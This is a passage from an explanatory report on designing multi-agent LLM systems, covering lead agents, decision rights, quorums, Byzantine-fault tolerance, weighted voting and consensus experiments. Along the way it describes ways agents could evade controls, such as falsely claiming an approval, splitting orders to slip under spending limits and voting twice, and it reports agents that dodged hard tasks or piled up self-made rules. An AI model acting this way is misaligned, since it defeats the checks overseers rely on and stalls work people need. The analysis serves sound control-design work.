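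The last row of the table shows the increase in token use minus the increase in speed, both relative to a single agent. A team that uses three times as many tokens and finishes twice as fast has a difference of 1. When tasks were assigned in advance, token use and speed typically rose by almost the same factor. In self-organised teams, token use grew with team size but speed did not. Assigning tasks in advance could still be wasteful when most of the subtasks had to be done in sequence, since teams then used 5.83 times as many tokens on average to work 1.13 times as fast.

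No way of organising a team can avoid this limit entirely. Amdahl's law, a standard result in computing, gives the greatest possible speed-up when s workers share a job and a proportion p of it can be done in parallel:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Five agents can work at most 3.57 times as fast as one when 90 per cent of the work can run in parallel, 1.67 times when half can, and 1.19 times when only 20 per cent can. The experiment used these three proportions, so even a perfect lead could have made five agents only 19 per cent faster than one on the most sequential projects.

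The comparison probably understates the trouble that self-organised teams had. The researchers stopped and repeated runs that went on too long. This happened 91 times, always with self-organised teams. They excluded runs that still had not finished after two more attempts.

The experiment does not show that a lead agent would have done as well as the fixed assignments, because an ordinary program made those assignments before each run, using a complete list of which subtasks depended on which. It gave each chain of dependent subtasks to one agent and shared out the rest. There was no live lead to crash, misjudge a worker or lose track of the plan, and Mieczkowski and colleagues leave fault tolerance to future work. The results do suggest that some of the benefit people attribute to a lead comes from having a clear plan. If the purchasing lead wrote its plan where the workers could read it,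 they might be able to continue for a while after the lead stopped, as long as the plan didn't need to change.

### Twenty equal agents at Cursor

Cursor, a company that makes AI programming tools, tried both approaches on much larger projects. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, a January 2026 post by Lin, describes how the company first gave all its agents equal status. They coordinated through a shared file, where each agent could see what the others were doing and claim a task. To stop two agents from claiming the same task, Cursor required an agent to lock the file first, which kept the others from changing it until that agent released the lock.

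Twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three because they spent most of their time waiting for the lock. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent needs ten minutes for each task and holds the lock for four of them. Only one agent can hold the lock at a time, so the group can finish at most one task every four minutes. A single agent would finish one every ten minutes, so the group does the work of at most two and a half agents, however many it has. A lead that took four minutes to approve each task would impose the same limit.

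The lock was also a single point of failure, even though no agent was in charge. Some agents failed while holding it, and others did not release it. Some changed the file without taking the lock. Cursor then removed the lock and let agents read the file freely, but rejected an agent's edit if the file had changed since that agent last read it. This was simpler, and it was more robust because a stopped agent no longer held up the others.

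With no agent responsible for the whole project, the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. They stayed busy for long periods without making real progress. Fault-injection experiments would not reveal this problem, since it can occur even when every agent is working and every message arrives.

Cursor then divided the work between planners, which explored the code and created tasks, and workers, which completed them. At the end of each cycle, a judge decided whether to continue, and the next cycle started fresh. Lin reports that this solved most of the coordination problems and let hundreds of workers run at once. In one project, the agents spent nearly a week building a web browser and wrote more than a million lines of code.

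Cursor's new design had several planners rather than a single lead, because planners could create further planners for particular parts of the project. Cursor also tried adding an integrator to check quality and resolve conflicts between workers, but removed it because it caused more bottlenecks than it solved. The workers could already handle conflicts themselves. Central planning was therefore useful without every piece of work having to pass through a central agent.

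The post is Cursor's account of its own product and gives no controlled comparison between the two designs. Cursor also changed its models and prompts during the work, and Lin considers the prompts more important than either the models or the software around them. Still, the account is consistent with Mieczkowski and colleagues' view that agents of equal standing can lose much of their time to coordination, and it adds a case in which no agent took on the hard work.

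### Which faults a lead helps with

A lead is most useful when it can catch a worker's mistakes or stop workers from undoing each other's work. It makes the group more fragile when the lead is wrong, or when the results it needs can reach it in only one way. None of these experiments stopped a lead partway through a task, so the entries for a crashed lead in the table below are inferred from how the groups are built. As *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) describes, groups designed to tolerate a dishonest lead can start a new round under another one, but most of the groups in these studies had no such arrangement.

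| Fault | Group with a lead | Chain | Group without a lead | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A worker produces wrong output | The lead may catch it, especially if it can compare several answers | Later agents build on it unless one of them checks | Other agents may catch it, but less reliably | Huang and colleagues, Xie and colleagues |
| The agent giving instructions is wrong | The error can reach every worker | The error passes down the chain | An agent that gives instructions can do similar harm | Xie and colleagues, Huang and colleagues |
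| The input that all agents share is wrong | Accuracy usually falls sharply | Accuracy usually falls sharply | Accuracy usually falls sharply | Yu and colleagues |
| Finished results go missing on the way to the decision | The task usually fails unless the worker resends them | The task usually fails unless the worker resends them | The task can succeed if a second path carries the results | Zhou and colleagues |
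| Several agents change the same work | Rare if each task has one owner | Rare if agents take turns | Common | Mieczkowski and colleagues |
| One worker is slow | Others wait if assignments are fixed | Later agents wait | Others can take over tasks that nobody has started | Mieczkowski and colleagues |
| An agent crashes | Losing a worker stops one function, and losing the lead stops new work | Work stops at that link | Others continue unless the agent held a lock or had a unique role | Structure of the groups, and Lin on locks |

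## How can decision rights be divided among agents?

A company can keep its lead agent but give some of that agent's decisions to others. The purchasing lead, for example, chooses the supplier, approves the spending, assigns tasks and cancels orders. The company could give each of these decision rights to a different agent without changing any agent's model. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) treats the distribution of decision authority as part of a design layer separate from both the agents and the information available to them.

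The company can divide decision rights by domain, stage, time, or the size or reversibility of the decision, and it can combine these methods. Each method removes one dependence but adds another.

### By domain

When authority is divided by domain, each agent decides alone within its own area. The finder would choose suppliers, the checker would accept or reject contracts, and the payer would decide when to pay. The lead would only assign the work. If the lead stopped, orders already under way could still proceed to payment because they would not need its approval.

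Each worker then becomes a single point of failure for its own area. No other agent can choose a supplier while the finder is down, and none has the authority to stop a finder that chooses badly. The agents' decisions may also conflict even when each is sensible. For example, the finder might pick the cheapest supplier, which wants half the money in advance, while the payer follows a rule never to pay more than a tenth in advance. Without the lead's approval step, no agent has the authority to resolve the conflict.

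This division works best when the areas are mostly independent. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an experimental feature called agent teams, in which one session leads and others work as its teammates. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* recommends giving each teammate its own set of files, because two teammates editing the same file overwrite each other's work. Purchasing is harder to divide this way because the price, contract terms and payment date all affect each other.

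### By stage

In a division by stage, one agent proposes, another approves and a third executes. Accountants call this separation of duties, and companies use it so that no employee can both authorise a payment and make it. The purchasing group already does part of this, since the lead approves orders and the payer pays for them. But the lead also chooses the supplier, so it approves its own choice. If the finder chose the supplier instead, the lead could reject a bad choice before the company paid.

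Separation of duties prevents one agent with a content or Byzantine fault from spending money alone. It also makes the group more vulnerable to crash faults, because every stage must now work for an order to go through. The approver becomes a new single point of failure because it can veto orders. If it wrongly rejects every order, it stops the group as completely as if it had crashed, while still appearing active.

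An agent may also get around the separation. For example, the finder could tell the payer that the lead approved an order the lead had rejected. Claude Code guards against this by labelling messages between agents as coming from another session, not from the user. A teammate cannot grant permission on the user's behalf or get around a refusal by asking another teammate to take the action. In the purchasing group, the payer could ignore the finder's claim and look for the approval in a record that only the lead can write to.

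### By size or reversibility

The company could let the finder place orders of up to £1,000 alone, require the lead's approval for orders up to £50,000, and require approval from both the lead and a member of staff for larger orders. It could also consider whether a decision can be undone. An order that the company can cancel for free within two weeks may need less checking than a smaller, non-refundable deposit.

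Small purchases would then continue without the lead, though large ones would still wait for it. But splitting a large purchase into small orders would bypass the limit. The 400 laptops cost £310,000, or £775 each, so a finder that ordered them one at a time would stay within its £1,000 limit. It might do this without intending to avoid the limit, perhaps because a supplier's website accepts only one laptop per order. A weekly cap on total spending would catch this.

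If the amount of checking depends on whether a decision is reversible, the agent that labels the decision also determines how closely it is checked. The company should therefore not let the agent that proposes a decision label it.

### By time

In a rotation, agents take turns holding the same authority. The purchasing lead and its two deputies could each lead for a week. The deputies would get practice, and the company would learn how well they lead before it had to rely on them. An agent with an unnoticed fault would also be in charge for only a week at a time.

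However, the group still depends on one agent at a time. If that agent crashes on Tuesday, the rotation doesn't replace it until the following week. The group could also lose track of its plan each time the lead changes.

Rotation also means that weaker agents lead some of the time. If the usual lead completes 95 per cent of orders successfully and two deputies each complete 85 per cent, equal turns give an average of 88.3 per cent. Over 1,000 orders, that is about 67 more failures than if the usual lead had handled them all. The company could reduce the number of extra failures by giving the deputies shorter turns or only small orders. Claude Code's agent teams do not allow rotation, because the main session remains the lead for as long as it exists and the user cannot promote a teammate.

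### Requiring both approvals or either one

When two agents review a proposal, the company must decide whether both must approve it or one approval is enough. The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared these rules in their 1986 paper *The Architecture of Economic Systems*. They called an organisation a hierarchy if a project needed approval at both levels, and a polyarchy if either decision-maker could accept it alone.

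Suppose two reviewers each pass 90 per cent of good proposals and 20 per cent of bad ones, and make their mistakes independently.

| Rule | Good proposals that pass | Bad proposals that pass |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 90% | 20% |
| Both must approve | 0.9² = 81% | 0.2² = 4% |
| Either approval is enough | 1 − 0.1² = 99% | 1 − 0.8² = 36% |

Requiring both approvals stops more bad proposals but blocks more good ones. If 900 of every 1,000 proposed orders are good, a second required approval stops 16 more bad orders and blocks 81 more good ones. It is then worthwhile only if a bad order costs the company more than about five times as much as a blocked good one, even before counting the cost of the extra review. If half the proposals are bad, the second approval stops 80 more bad orders and blocks 45 more good ones, so it is worthwhile even if a bad order costs somewhat less than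 a blocked good one. Sah and Stiglitz likewise found that the better rule depends on the mix of projects.

If one reviewer passes a proposal with probability p, requiring a second approval lowers its chance of passing by p(1 − p), and letting either reviewer approve it raises that chance by the same amount. In the group where 900 of 1,000 orders are good, accepting either approval therefore lets through 81 more good orders and 16 more bad ones than a single reviewer would. The purchasing company might require both approvals for laptops but accept either one for printer paper, because the office needs the paper and a mistaken order costs little.

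A crash also affects the rules differently. If each reviewer is available 99 per cent of the time and they fail independently, both are available 98.01 per cent of the time, so a rule that requires both stops approvals for about seven days a year. If either is enough, approvals stop for less than an hour a year. Requiring both therefore lets through the fewest bad orders but is also the most likely to leave approvals blocked by a crash.

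These figures assume that the reviewers make mistakes independently. If they were identical copies that always made the same mistakes, 90 per cent of good proposals and 20 per cent of bad ones would pass under either rule. In *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich describes a case from the paper *Agents of Chaos* in which two agents correctly rejected an attempt to trick them. But both had relied on the same sign of identity, which might have been compromised, and they treated their agreement as a second check.

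### Formal and real authority

The agent with the right to decide may have little influence over the outcome. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A manager with formal authority who lacks the information to judge a proposal may follow the recommendation of a subordinate who has it, if their interests are close enough. The subordinate then has real authority over the decision.

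Suppose the finder receives eight quotes for the laptops and sends the lead only the three cheapest. The lead cannot know that one of the five suppliers the finder ruled out offered a much better warranty. Giving a deputy the right of approval would not help, because the deputy would see the same three quotes. To give the approver real authority, the company would have to let it see all eight quotes.

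Overwork can have the same effect as missing information. Suppose the lead examines only one proposal in ten and approves the rest unread. If it passes 20 per cent of the bad proposals that it examines, the share of all bad proposals that pass is

0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 1 = 92 per cent.

The company's records would still show the lead's approval on every order.

In Claude Code's agent teams, a teammate that formally needs the lead's approval for a plan has the real authority over that plan, because the approval is automatic. If the user puts the lead in plan mode before it creates a teammate, that teammate can only read files until it has prepared a plan. It then asks the lead for approval. According to Anthropic, as of October 2026, Claude Code approves this request in the lead's session as soon as it arrives, without the lead reviewing it. The teammate can then start making changes.

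The user still has some control over the teammate, whose edits and commands are subject to permission prompts that the user answers in the lead's session. These prompts cover only individual actions, so a user could approve a series of harmless-looking edits without noticing that the plan behind them is wrong. If the user has told the lead to skip permission prompts, its teammates skip them too, and neither the plan nor the actions wait for approval. Users can also attach a program that runs when an agent tries to mark a task as complete and can block it from doing so.

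Aghion and Tirole also saw an advantage in giving formal authority to subordinates, who may put more effort into gathering information when they expect to make the decision. It is unclear whether this applies to language-model agents, whose effort depends on their training and instructions. The problem of an approver who knows too little applies more directly to these agents.

### When a coordinating agent improves on a vote

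Even a well-informed coordinator can do harm by overturning good decisions. In *Leadership as Coordination Control*, Kwak (2026) tested when coordination improves on a simple vote. Three agents running on the same model first answered each question independently, and Kwak recorded the majority answer. Several versions of the team then continued from these answers, each with a different form of coordination, so any difference from the first vote came from the later discussion.

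Kwak based three coordinators on theories of human leadership. The "transactional" one accepted answers that met a standard and asked for revisions to the rest. The "transformational" one gave the team a shared goal and told each agent to explore a different line of reasoning. The "situational" one reopened the discussion when the agents disagreed and otherwise ended it. In another version of the team, the agents discussed the question without a coordinator.

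Kwak tested the coordinators with three models on common-sense questions, competing explanations, judgements about social norms, and a mixture of all of these. Accuracy rose clearly above that of the first vote in only two of the 36 comparisons. Both involved Llama 4 Scout, the weakest of the three models, on social norms, where its first vote was right only about 43 per cent of the time. The situational coordinator raised accuracy by 8.7 percentage points and the transformational one by 5.7. The transactional coordinator never changed accuracy by more than 1.3 points, because it nearly always accepted the first majority.

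A coordinator's effect depends on how often it repairs a wrong first vote (recovery) and how often it spoils a right one (breakage):

gain = P(first vote wrong) × recovery − P(first vote right) × breakage.

Over all the main tests, the situational coordinator repaired 14.0 per cent of wrong votes and spoiled 4.1 per cent of right ones. At these rates, it improves the results only if the first vote is wrong more than about 23 per cent of the time. On Llama's social-norm questions, it repaired 28 per cent and spoiled 18 per cent, so the gain was

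0.57 × 0.28 − 0.43 × 0.18 ≈ 0.08.

Coordination did not always help when the first vote was unreliable. On the same social-norm questions, the first vote of Google's Gemma model was wrong 61 per cent of the time, but the situational coordinator corrected only 4 per cent of these errors and slightly lowered overall accuracy. On difficult mathematics problems, Llama's first vote was right 60.4 per cent of the time. Accuracy rose to 73.6 per cent after discussion without a coordinator, but only to 68.0 per cent with the situational coordinator. A coordinator therefore helped only when the first vote was often wrong, the agents could find a better answer, and ordinary discussion did not already lead them to it. Of the 24 combinations of model and task that Kwak examined, only Llama on social norms met all three conditions.

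Kwak also tried a language model that coordinated the team in its own words, without any of these rules, which is closer to the way many lead agents work. With Gemma, results were 5.7 to 8.3 points worse than the first vote on all four kinds of task. The coordinator changed right answers to wrong ones and corrected almost no wrong answers.

Kwak presents the three conditions as a hypothesis because only one case supports the claim that coordination helps when they are met. The agents in the study also all saw the same question instead of dividing up a larger job, whereas the purchasing lead combines information from workers who each see only part of an order. The study is more relevant to narrower questions, such as whether the lead should be able to overrule two deputies who have seen the same quotes and agree on a supplier. If the deputies are usually right, that power may do more harm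 than good.

### Gaps and overlaps

A division of authority has a gap if no agent is allowed to make a necessary decision, and an overlap if two agents can each make the same decision separately. Suppose the laptop supplier goes bankrupt after the finder has chosen it, the checker has accepted the contract and the payer has sent the deposit. If the company divided authority by domain and forgot to assign cancellations, none of these agents is allowed to cancel the order. If it gave that right to both the finder and the lead, each might cancel the order and buy 400 replacements from a different firm.

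Claude Code's agent teams have both problems. Teammates sometimes fail to mark a task as complete, which blocks the tasks that depend on it. The user then has to correct the task's status or ask the lead to prompt the teammate. Work can overlap when the lead starts doing tasks itself instead of waiting for its teammates. A file lock prevents two teammates from claiming the same task at once.

Permission to decide does not guarantee that an agent will act. Cursor's agents of equal standing could claim any task, yet they avoided the hard ones. The company therefore has to assign responsibility for each decision as well as the right to make it. The purchasing company could write down who decides what and who takes over if that agent is unavailable:

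| Decision | Responsible | If unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a supplier | Finder | Second deputy |
| Accept a contract | Checker | A person in the legal department |
| Approve up to £50,000 | Lead | First deputy |
| Approve more than £50,000 | Lead and a person in finance | First deputy for the lead, another person for finance |
| Send a payment | Payer | A person in finance |
| Cancel an order | Lead | First deputy |
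| Anything not listed | A person in purchasing | Another person in purchasing |

The table gives the two deputies different duties so that neither approves its own choice of supplier. The last row covers decisions nobody anticipated.

Agents may still interpret such a table differently. "Choose a supplier" might or might not include negotiating a new price with an existing supplier. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov point out that the meaning of messages between language-model agents can drift over several exchanges even when no step contains an obvious error. The company can reduce this risk by enforcing the most important limits in software, as it already does with the bank connection.

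Free Systems' *Training AI to Govern for Us* describes a Stanford class in which thirty students each had an agent that voted on shareholder proposals and could sell its vote to other agents. Once an agent accepted a deal, the software cast its vote as agreed, whatever the agent wrote afterwards. This settled who controlled the vote, but agents still made poor deals, often paying others that were already voting their way.

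### Rules that crowd out the work

Agents that can write their own rules may spend most of their time doing so. Andy Hall, the political scientist who ran the Stanford class, had earlier given a group of Claude agents different goals and a fixed pool of tokens to share in each session. Their combined demands exceeded the supply, so they had to compromise. They could propose, debate, amend and vote on policies, and Hall encouraged them to write a constitution as they went.

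After twelve sessions, the constitution had grown from fewer than 200 words to almost 10,000. Free Systems reports that the agents were spending nearly all their debating time on changes to procedure and very little on policy. Their language had become so hard to follow that they worried about loopholes they could no longer track. Kozobarich adds that the agents recognised that they could get bogged down in process but kept adding rules.

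Hall's brief account of this experiment describes no comparison group, so it is unclear how much of the growth came from his encouragement to write a constitution. Kozobarich found a similar pattern in the AI Village, a long-running project in which agents from several developers work together on open-ended goals. While raising money for Doctors Without Borders, the agents put more effort into helping donors verify the campaign than into reaching them. They had some reason to, since donors might distrust a campaign run by AI and the agents were not allowed to contact strangers.

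In the purchasing group, checks could accumulate as the agents respond reasonably to mistakes. After the laptops arrive without graphics cards, the agents add a rule that the checker must compare every order with the original request. After a late delivery, they add another approval for delivery dates. Each rule might prevent a real error, but every order has to pass all of them. If each check wrongly blocks 2 per cent of good orders and the checks err independently, ten checks block about 18 per cent of good orders (1 − 0.98¹⁰).

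The company could let the agents propose new rules but allow only its staff to adopt them. Staff would have to find time to review the proposals, but orders could meanwhile continue under the existing rules. The company could also give each rule an expiry date, so that the rule lapses unless someone shows that it still catches errors.

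## How many agents must agree before the group acts?

With a third approver, the group can act when any two of the three agree, which is stricter than accepting a single approval and less strict than requiring all of them. The number of agents that must agree is called the quorum. Its size should depend on how many agents may fail at once and on whether a failed agent stops responding or misleads the others.

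Suppose the purchasing company gives the lead and its two deputies one vote each on every order, with a quorum of two. If each is available 99 per cent of the time and they fail independently, the share of time in which at least two are available is

0.99³ + 3 × 0.99² × 0.01 ≈ 0.9997.

Approvals then stop for about two and a half hours a year, instead of the seven days when two approvers must both agree.

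### Safety and liveness

In distributed computing, a voting rule has safety if the group never makes conflicting decisions, and liveness if it eventually reaches a decision. A rule would violate safety if it let agents order the same 400 laptops from two firms, and liveness if no firm ever got enough votes for the agents to place the order.

If one vote out of three were enough, the group could act as long as any approver was running, but the lead and a deputy might each order from a different firm. Requiring all three votes would prevent conflicting orders, but a single crash would stop the group. With a quorum of two, the group can still act after one agent crashes and still avoids conflicting orders.

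Agents can reach consensus on a wrong decision. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the classical definition of consensus, which has three requirements. Any value that a working agent decides on must have come from a working agent, no two working agents may decide on different values, and every working agent must eventually decide. If three agents reviewing an order all misread 400 laptops as 4,000 and vote for the larger order, they meet all three requirements.

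### Why two quorums must overlap

Let n be the number of agents and f the number that may fail. Other agents can't tell a crashed agent from a slow one, so a group that waits for more than n − f votes may wait forever. The quorum can therefore be no larger than n − f.

Any two quorums of size q have at least 2q − n agents in common. If failed agents only go silent, one common agent is enough to prevent conflicting decisions, because a working agent does not vote for two firms on the same order. With q = n − f, this means

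2(n − f) − n ≥ 1, so n ≥ 2f + 1.

The group therefore needs three agents and a quorum of two to survive one crash. Once the lead and the first deputy have chosen firm A, firm B cannot get two votes, because only the second deputy can still vote for it. If the three agents vote for three different firms, they have to vote again, and the members of the new quorum must first report their earlier votes. Since the new quorum overlaps with every earlier one, at least one member knows of any decision already made.

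A Byzantine agent breaks this arrangement because it can vote twice. Suppose the second deputy tells the lead it votes for firm A and tells the first deputy it votes for firm B. If the lead prefers A and the first deputy prefers B, each counts two votes for its own choice and believes it has a quorum, so the company buys 800 laptops. Raising the quorum to three would prevent this, but the faulty deputy could then block every order by staying silent.

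To be safe, any two quorums must share at least f + 1 agents, so that at least one of them is honest:

2(n − f) − n ≥ f + 1, so n ≥ 3f + 1.

Tolerating one Byzantine agent requires four agents and a quorum of three. Any two groups of three share at least two members. At most one of these is faulty, and the other votes for only one firm, so two firms can't both reach a quorum. If the faulty agent stays silent, the remaining three can still form a quorum.

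| Failures to survive | Crash faults | Byzantine faults |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 agents, quorum of 2 | 4 agents, quorum of 3 |
| 2 | 5 agents, quorum of 3 | 7 agents, quorum of 5 |
| 3 | 7 agents, quorum of 4 | 10 agents, quorum of 7 |

A group of four agents can survive only one crash, the same as a group of three. With four agents, two quorums of two could have no member in common, so the quorum has to rise to three.

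The agents also need enough ways to reach each other. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) cites a classical result for networks in which some agents have no direct link. To tolerate f Byzantine agents, such a network must have 3f + 1 members and stay connected after losing any 2f of them. If every message in a hierarchy passes through the lead, losing the lead disconnects the other agents. No voting method can therefore guarantee agreement in that hierarchy if even one agent is Byzantine, however many workers the company adds.

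### Majority voting and accuracy

Agents that follow all the rules may still vote for the wrong option. If three agents choose between two options, each is right 80 per cent of the time and they make mistakes independently, the majority is right with probability

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896.

If five agents are each right 80 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 94.2 per cent of the time. This follows from Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. The theorem also shows that voting makes a group less accurate than a single agent when each agent is wrong more often than right. If each of three agents is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right 35.2 per cent of the time. The 94.2 per cent figure is too optimistic if the agents tend to make the same mistakes. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes this problem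 in agents that share a base model.

The purchasing group's approvers are not equally good. Suppose the lead is right 95 per cent of the time and each deputy 70 per cent. With equal votes, the group is right if the lead is right and at least one deputy agrees, or if the lead is wrong and both deputies are right:

0.95 × (1 − 0.3²) + 0.05 × 0.7² = 0.889.

The vote turns 50 wrong decisions per 1,000 into 111. The company would do better to ignore the deputies.

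### Weighting votes by ability

Perhaps the lead should simply have a bigger vote. If the two options are equally likely beforehand, a vote from an agent that is right with probability p multiplies the odds in favour of its choice by p/(1 − p). For the lead, that factor is 0.95/0.05 = 19. For a deputy it is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33. When the agents make mistakes independently, these factors multiply and their logarithms add up, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) also states for groups of language models. The most accurate voting rule therefore gives each agent the weight

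w = log(p/(1 − p)).

In natural logarithms, the lead's weight is 2.94 and each deputy's is 0.85, so the two deputies together, at 1.69, can never outvote the lead. Even when both disagree with it, the odds are about 3.5 to 1 that the lead is right. The most accurate rule therefore gives the lead all the authority. The lead also holds 63 per cent of the total weight, so if it stops, the deputies cannot reach a majority, and the group is as dependent on the lead as it would be without voting.

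With these deputies, the company can't have both the lead's accuracy and independence from the lead. Equal votes result in 61 extra mistakes per 1,000 orders while the lead is working, but they prevent any single agent from pushing through a bad order and let the deputies carry on if the lead crashes. With a quorum of two, the deputies alone would agree on only 58 per cent of orders and be right on about 84 per cent of those.

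Better deputies remove the conflict. Once each is right more than about 81 per cent of the time, their combined weight exceeds the lead's, and equal votes become the most accurate rule. With two deputies at 85 per cent, the group would be right 96.5 per cent of the time, more often than the lead alone. Adding more deputies at 70 per cent helps much less. It takes four of them to outweigh the lead, and the best rule for all five agents is right 95.4 per cent of the time.

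The group could also follow the lead unless both deputies disagree with it, in which case it would ask a person. Both deputies would disagree with the lead on 110 of every 1,000 orders. The lead would be wrong on about 25 of those, so a person who always chose correctly would correct about half of the lead's mistakes. The group would still stop if the lead crashed.

The company would also have to estimate the weights, which change with the task. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* describes an earlier system, Trusted MultiLLMN, that weights votes by reputation and requires more than two-thirds of the weight for a decision. Under this rule, an agent that earned a third of the weight could block every decision by not voting.

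### Aegean

Classical voting assumes that an agent does not change its mind, but language-model agents often do after reading each other's reasoning. Ruan and colleagues give the example of three agents solving a maths problem whose answer is 13. Two of them first say 17, so a group that acted on the first majority would be wrong. After the agents exchange their reasoning, one of the two switches to 13, which becomes the majority answer.

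Their protocol, Aegean, published in December 2025, therefore requires agreement to last. A lead sends the task to all the agents, collects answers from a quorum, and sends those answers back to everyone for revision. This repeats until at least α agents have given the same answer in β consecutive rounds. With α = 2 and β = 2, the group in the example would not act on 17, because that majority lasted only one round. It would act on 13 once that answer had kept its majority for two rounds.

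The lead does not wait for slow agents once it has a quorum, which matters because the models differed greatly in speed. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the fastest of three models took 5.8 seconds per round and the slowest took 370.6. Aegean was 1.2 to 20 times as fast as a system that waited for every agent in every round, and its accuracy was at most 2.5 percentage points lower. The twentyfold gain came under the heaviest load, against a version of that system that allowed six rounds. With commercial models, Aegean was 2.7 to 6.2 times as fast.

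Ruan and colleagues also varied the two thresholds. On school-level maths problems, three agents were right 85 per cent of the time when one round of agreement was enough and about 98 per cent when they needed two. Requiring three or four rounds took longer without improving accuracy. On olympiad problems, five agents got almost nothing right when the group accepted the first answer from any of them. Accuracy rose to about 43 per cent when three had to agree. Requiring all five to agree took 26 per cent longer and was no more accurate.

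Aegean protects only against crash faults, and it keeps a lead agent, which the others replace by election if it becomes unreachable. Its guarantee that answers never get worse depends on the strong assumption that an agent that reads several answers will produce one at least as good as the best of them. To test this, the researchers showed a weak model, Llama 3.1 8B, the answers of a stronger one, DeepSeek-R1. Llama's accuracy on the AIME problems rose from 3 to 54.4 per cent, but DeepSeek-R1 had been right on 70 per cent, so Llama must have answered some problems wrongly even after seeing the correct answer.

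### A protocol without a lead

The July 2025 paper *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* argues against having a lead. An attacker knows which agent to target, and several malicious leads in a row can cause a long delay because each new round requires slow calls to language models. An honest lead can also do harm if the others vote only on its proposal. Suppose seven agents each have an answer and the lead's is the fourth best. The three agents with worse answers vote for it, and the lead's own vote gives it a majority, even though three agents had better answers.

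In the paper's system, DecentLLMs, worker agents answer the question separately. Evaluator agents then score every answer on five criteria, such as whether it contradicts known facts, and send their scores to each other. Each evaluator combines the scores using the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to them. For a single criterion, this is the ordinary median. If three honest evaluators score an answer 80, 82 and 84 on one criterion and two malicious ones score it 0, the average is 49.2 but the median is 80. The system then chooses the answer with the best combined score.

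With eight honest evaluators, the system withstood six malicious ones but chose a malicious worker's answer when the researchers added a seventh. Six is far more than the one-third limit allows, because the system makes stronger assumptions. Messages must arrive within a known time, so silence after the deadline counts as a fault. Agents also sign their messages and use a broadcast method that prevents them from sending conflicting messages to different agents.

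On 100 difficult multiple-choice questions, DecentLLMs got 71 right, compared with 64 for a method in which two-thirds of the agents had to accept a lead's proposal and 50 for one that required a simple majority. For those two methods, the researchers assumed each time that the lead had the worst answer that could still win enough votes, rather than running them with real leads. A typical lead would do better. The evaluators also included much stronger models than any of the workers, and the comparison does not show how well those models would have answered the questions themselves.

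Without a lead, the group depends on the evaluators' judgement instead. In one example with ten answers, the winning answer was correct, but a wrong answer scored 83.0, above correct answers that scored 80.4 and 55.6.

### Groups that cannot agree

Both protocols use ordinary software to count votes and decide when to stop. Several experiments in 2026 tested whether language-model agents can reach agreement by themselves. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent in groups of 4, 8 or 16 a random whole number from 0 to 50. All the agents in a group had to settle on one of their starting numbers within 50 rounds, and none had any reason to prefer one number over another.

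Only 41.6 per cent of 600 runs succeeded, even though every agent was honest. The larger model, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4 per cent of its runs and the smaller, Qwen3-8B, in 15.8 per cent. Groups of 16 did worse than groups of four. Telling the Qwen3-14B agents that some of the others might be malicious lowered their success rate from 75.4 to 59.1 per cent. In most failed runs, the agents ran out of time (a failure of liveness). Adding malicious agents also mainly prevented agreement and rarely led the group to an invalid number.

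Anand and Pappas ran a similar game with 15 honest agents on a very small model, Llama 3.2 3B. Groups often failed to agree even when they had more than enough honest members for a classical algorithm to succeed. The researchers then added a filter that removed the f highest and f lowest numbers before each agent saw them. If f is 1 and the numbers are 2, 24, 25, 25 and 49, the agent sees only 24, 25 and 25. With two malicious agents and no filter, between zero and eight of ten runs succeeded, depending on how randomly the model chose its words. With the filter, all ten did. Even without malicious agents, the filter raised the success rate from 60 to 100 per cent. However, the malicious agents had instructions to push towards the extremes, which are what this filter removes.

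Newer models can reach agreement much more often than older ones. In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*, Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann (2026) had 36 agents choose between red and blue. Each agent saw only its neighbours' choices and earned £0.20 if everyone settled on its preferred colour, £0.15 if everyone settled on the other, and nothing otherwise. Six older open models agreed in 165 of 2,160 games (8%), while GPT-5.6 Sol agreed in 129 of 180 (72%), though the two sets of games did not cover all the same conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol agents gave up their preferred colour more readily and used messages to tell neighbours what was happening elsewhere in the network.

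The structure of the network could still prevent agreement. When the researchers arranged the agents in nine tight clusters of four, GPT-5.6 Sol agents reached agreement in 18 of 30 games when neighbours could message each other, and in none when they could not. Agents that follow the majority can get stuck. If each cluster has settled on its own colour, most agents already match most of their neighbours, so they have no reason to change.

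### Groups that agree on the wrong answer

When a question has a right answer, agents can agree on a wrong one much more often than they fail to agree. In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) had three different models debate 4,158 multiple-choice questions from eight subjects over four rounds. By the end, the models agreed on the right answer to 3,434 questions and on a wrong answer to 586, and they still disagreed on 138. Of the 1,963 questions on which they had disagreed at first, they ended up agreeing on a wrong answer to 23.9 per cent.

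These agents could persuade each other of something false, whereas any of the starting numbers was an acceptable answer in the number game. Discussion can also lose information. In *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), groups reached the wrong judgement in 19.2 per cent of cases that a single model had judged correctly when it had all the facts. Adding agents does not reliably help. Pitre and colleagues found that 11.4 per cent of debates among three agents, and 17.7 per cent among seven, ended with a wrong answer even though a minority had the correct one.

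For the purchasing company, a failure to agree is easier to handle than unanimous approval of a bad order. If the agents haven't agreed within a time limit, a person can decide. But if they all approve a bad order, the vote gives no sign that anything is wrong.

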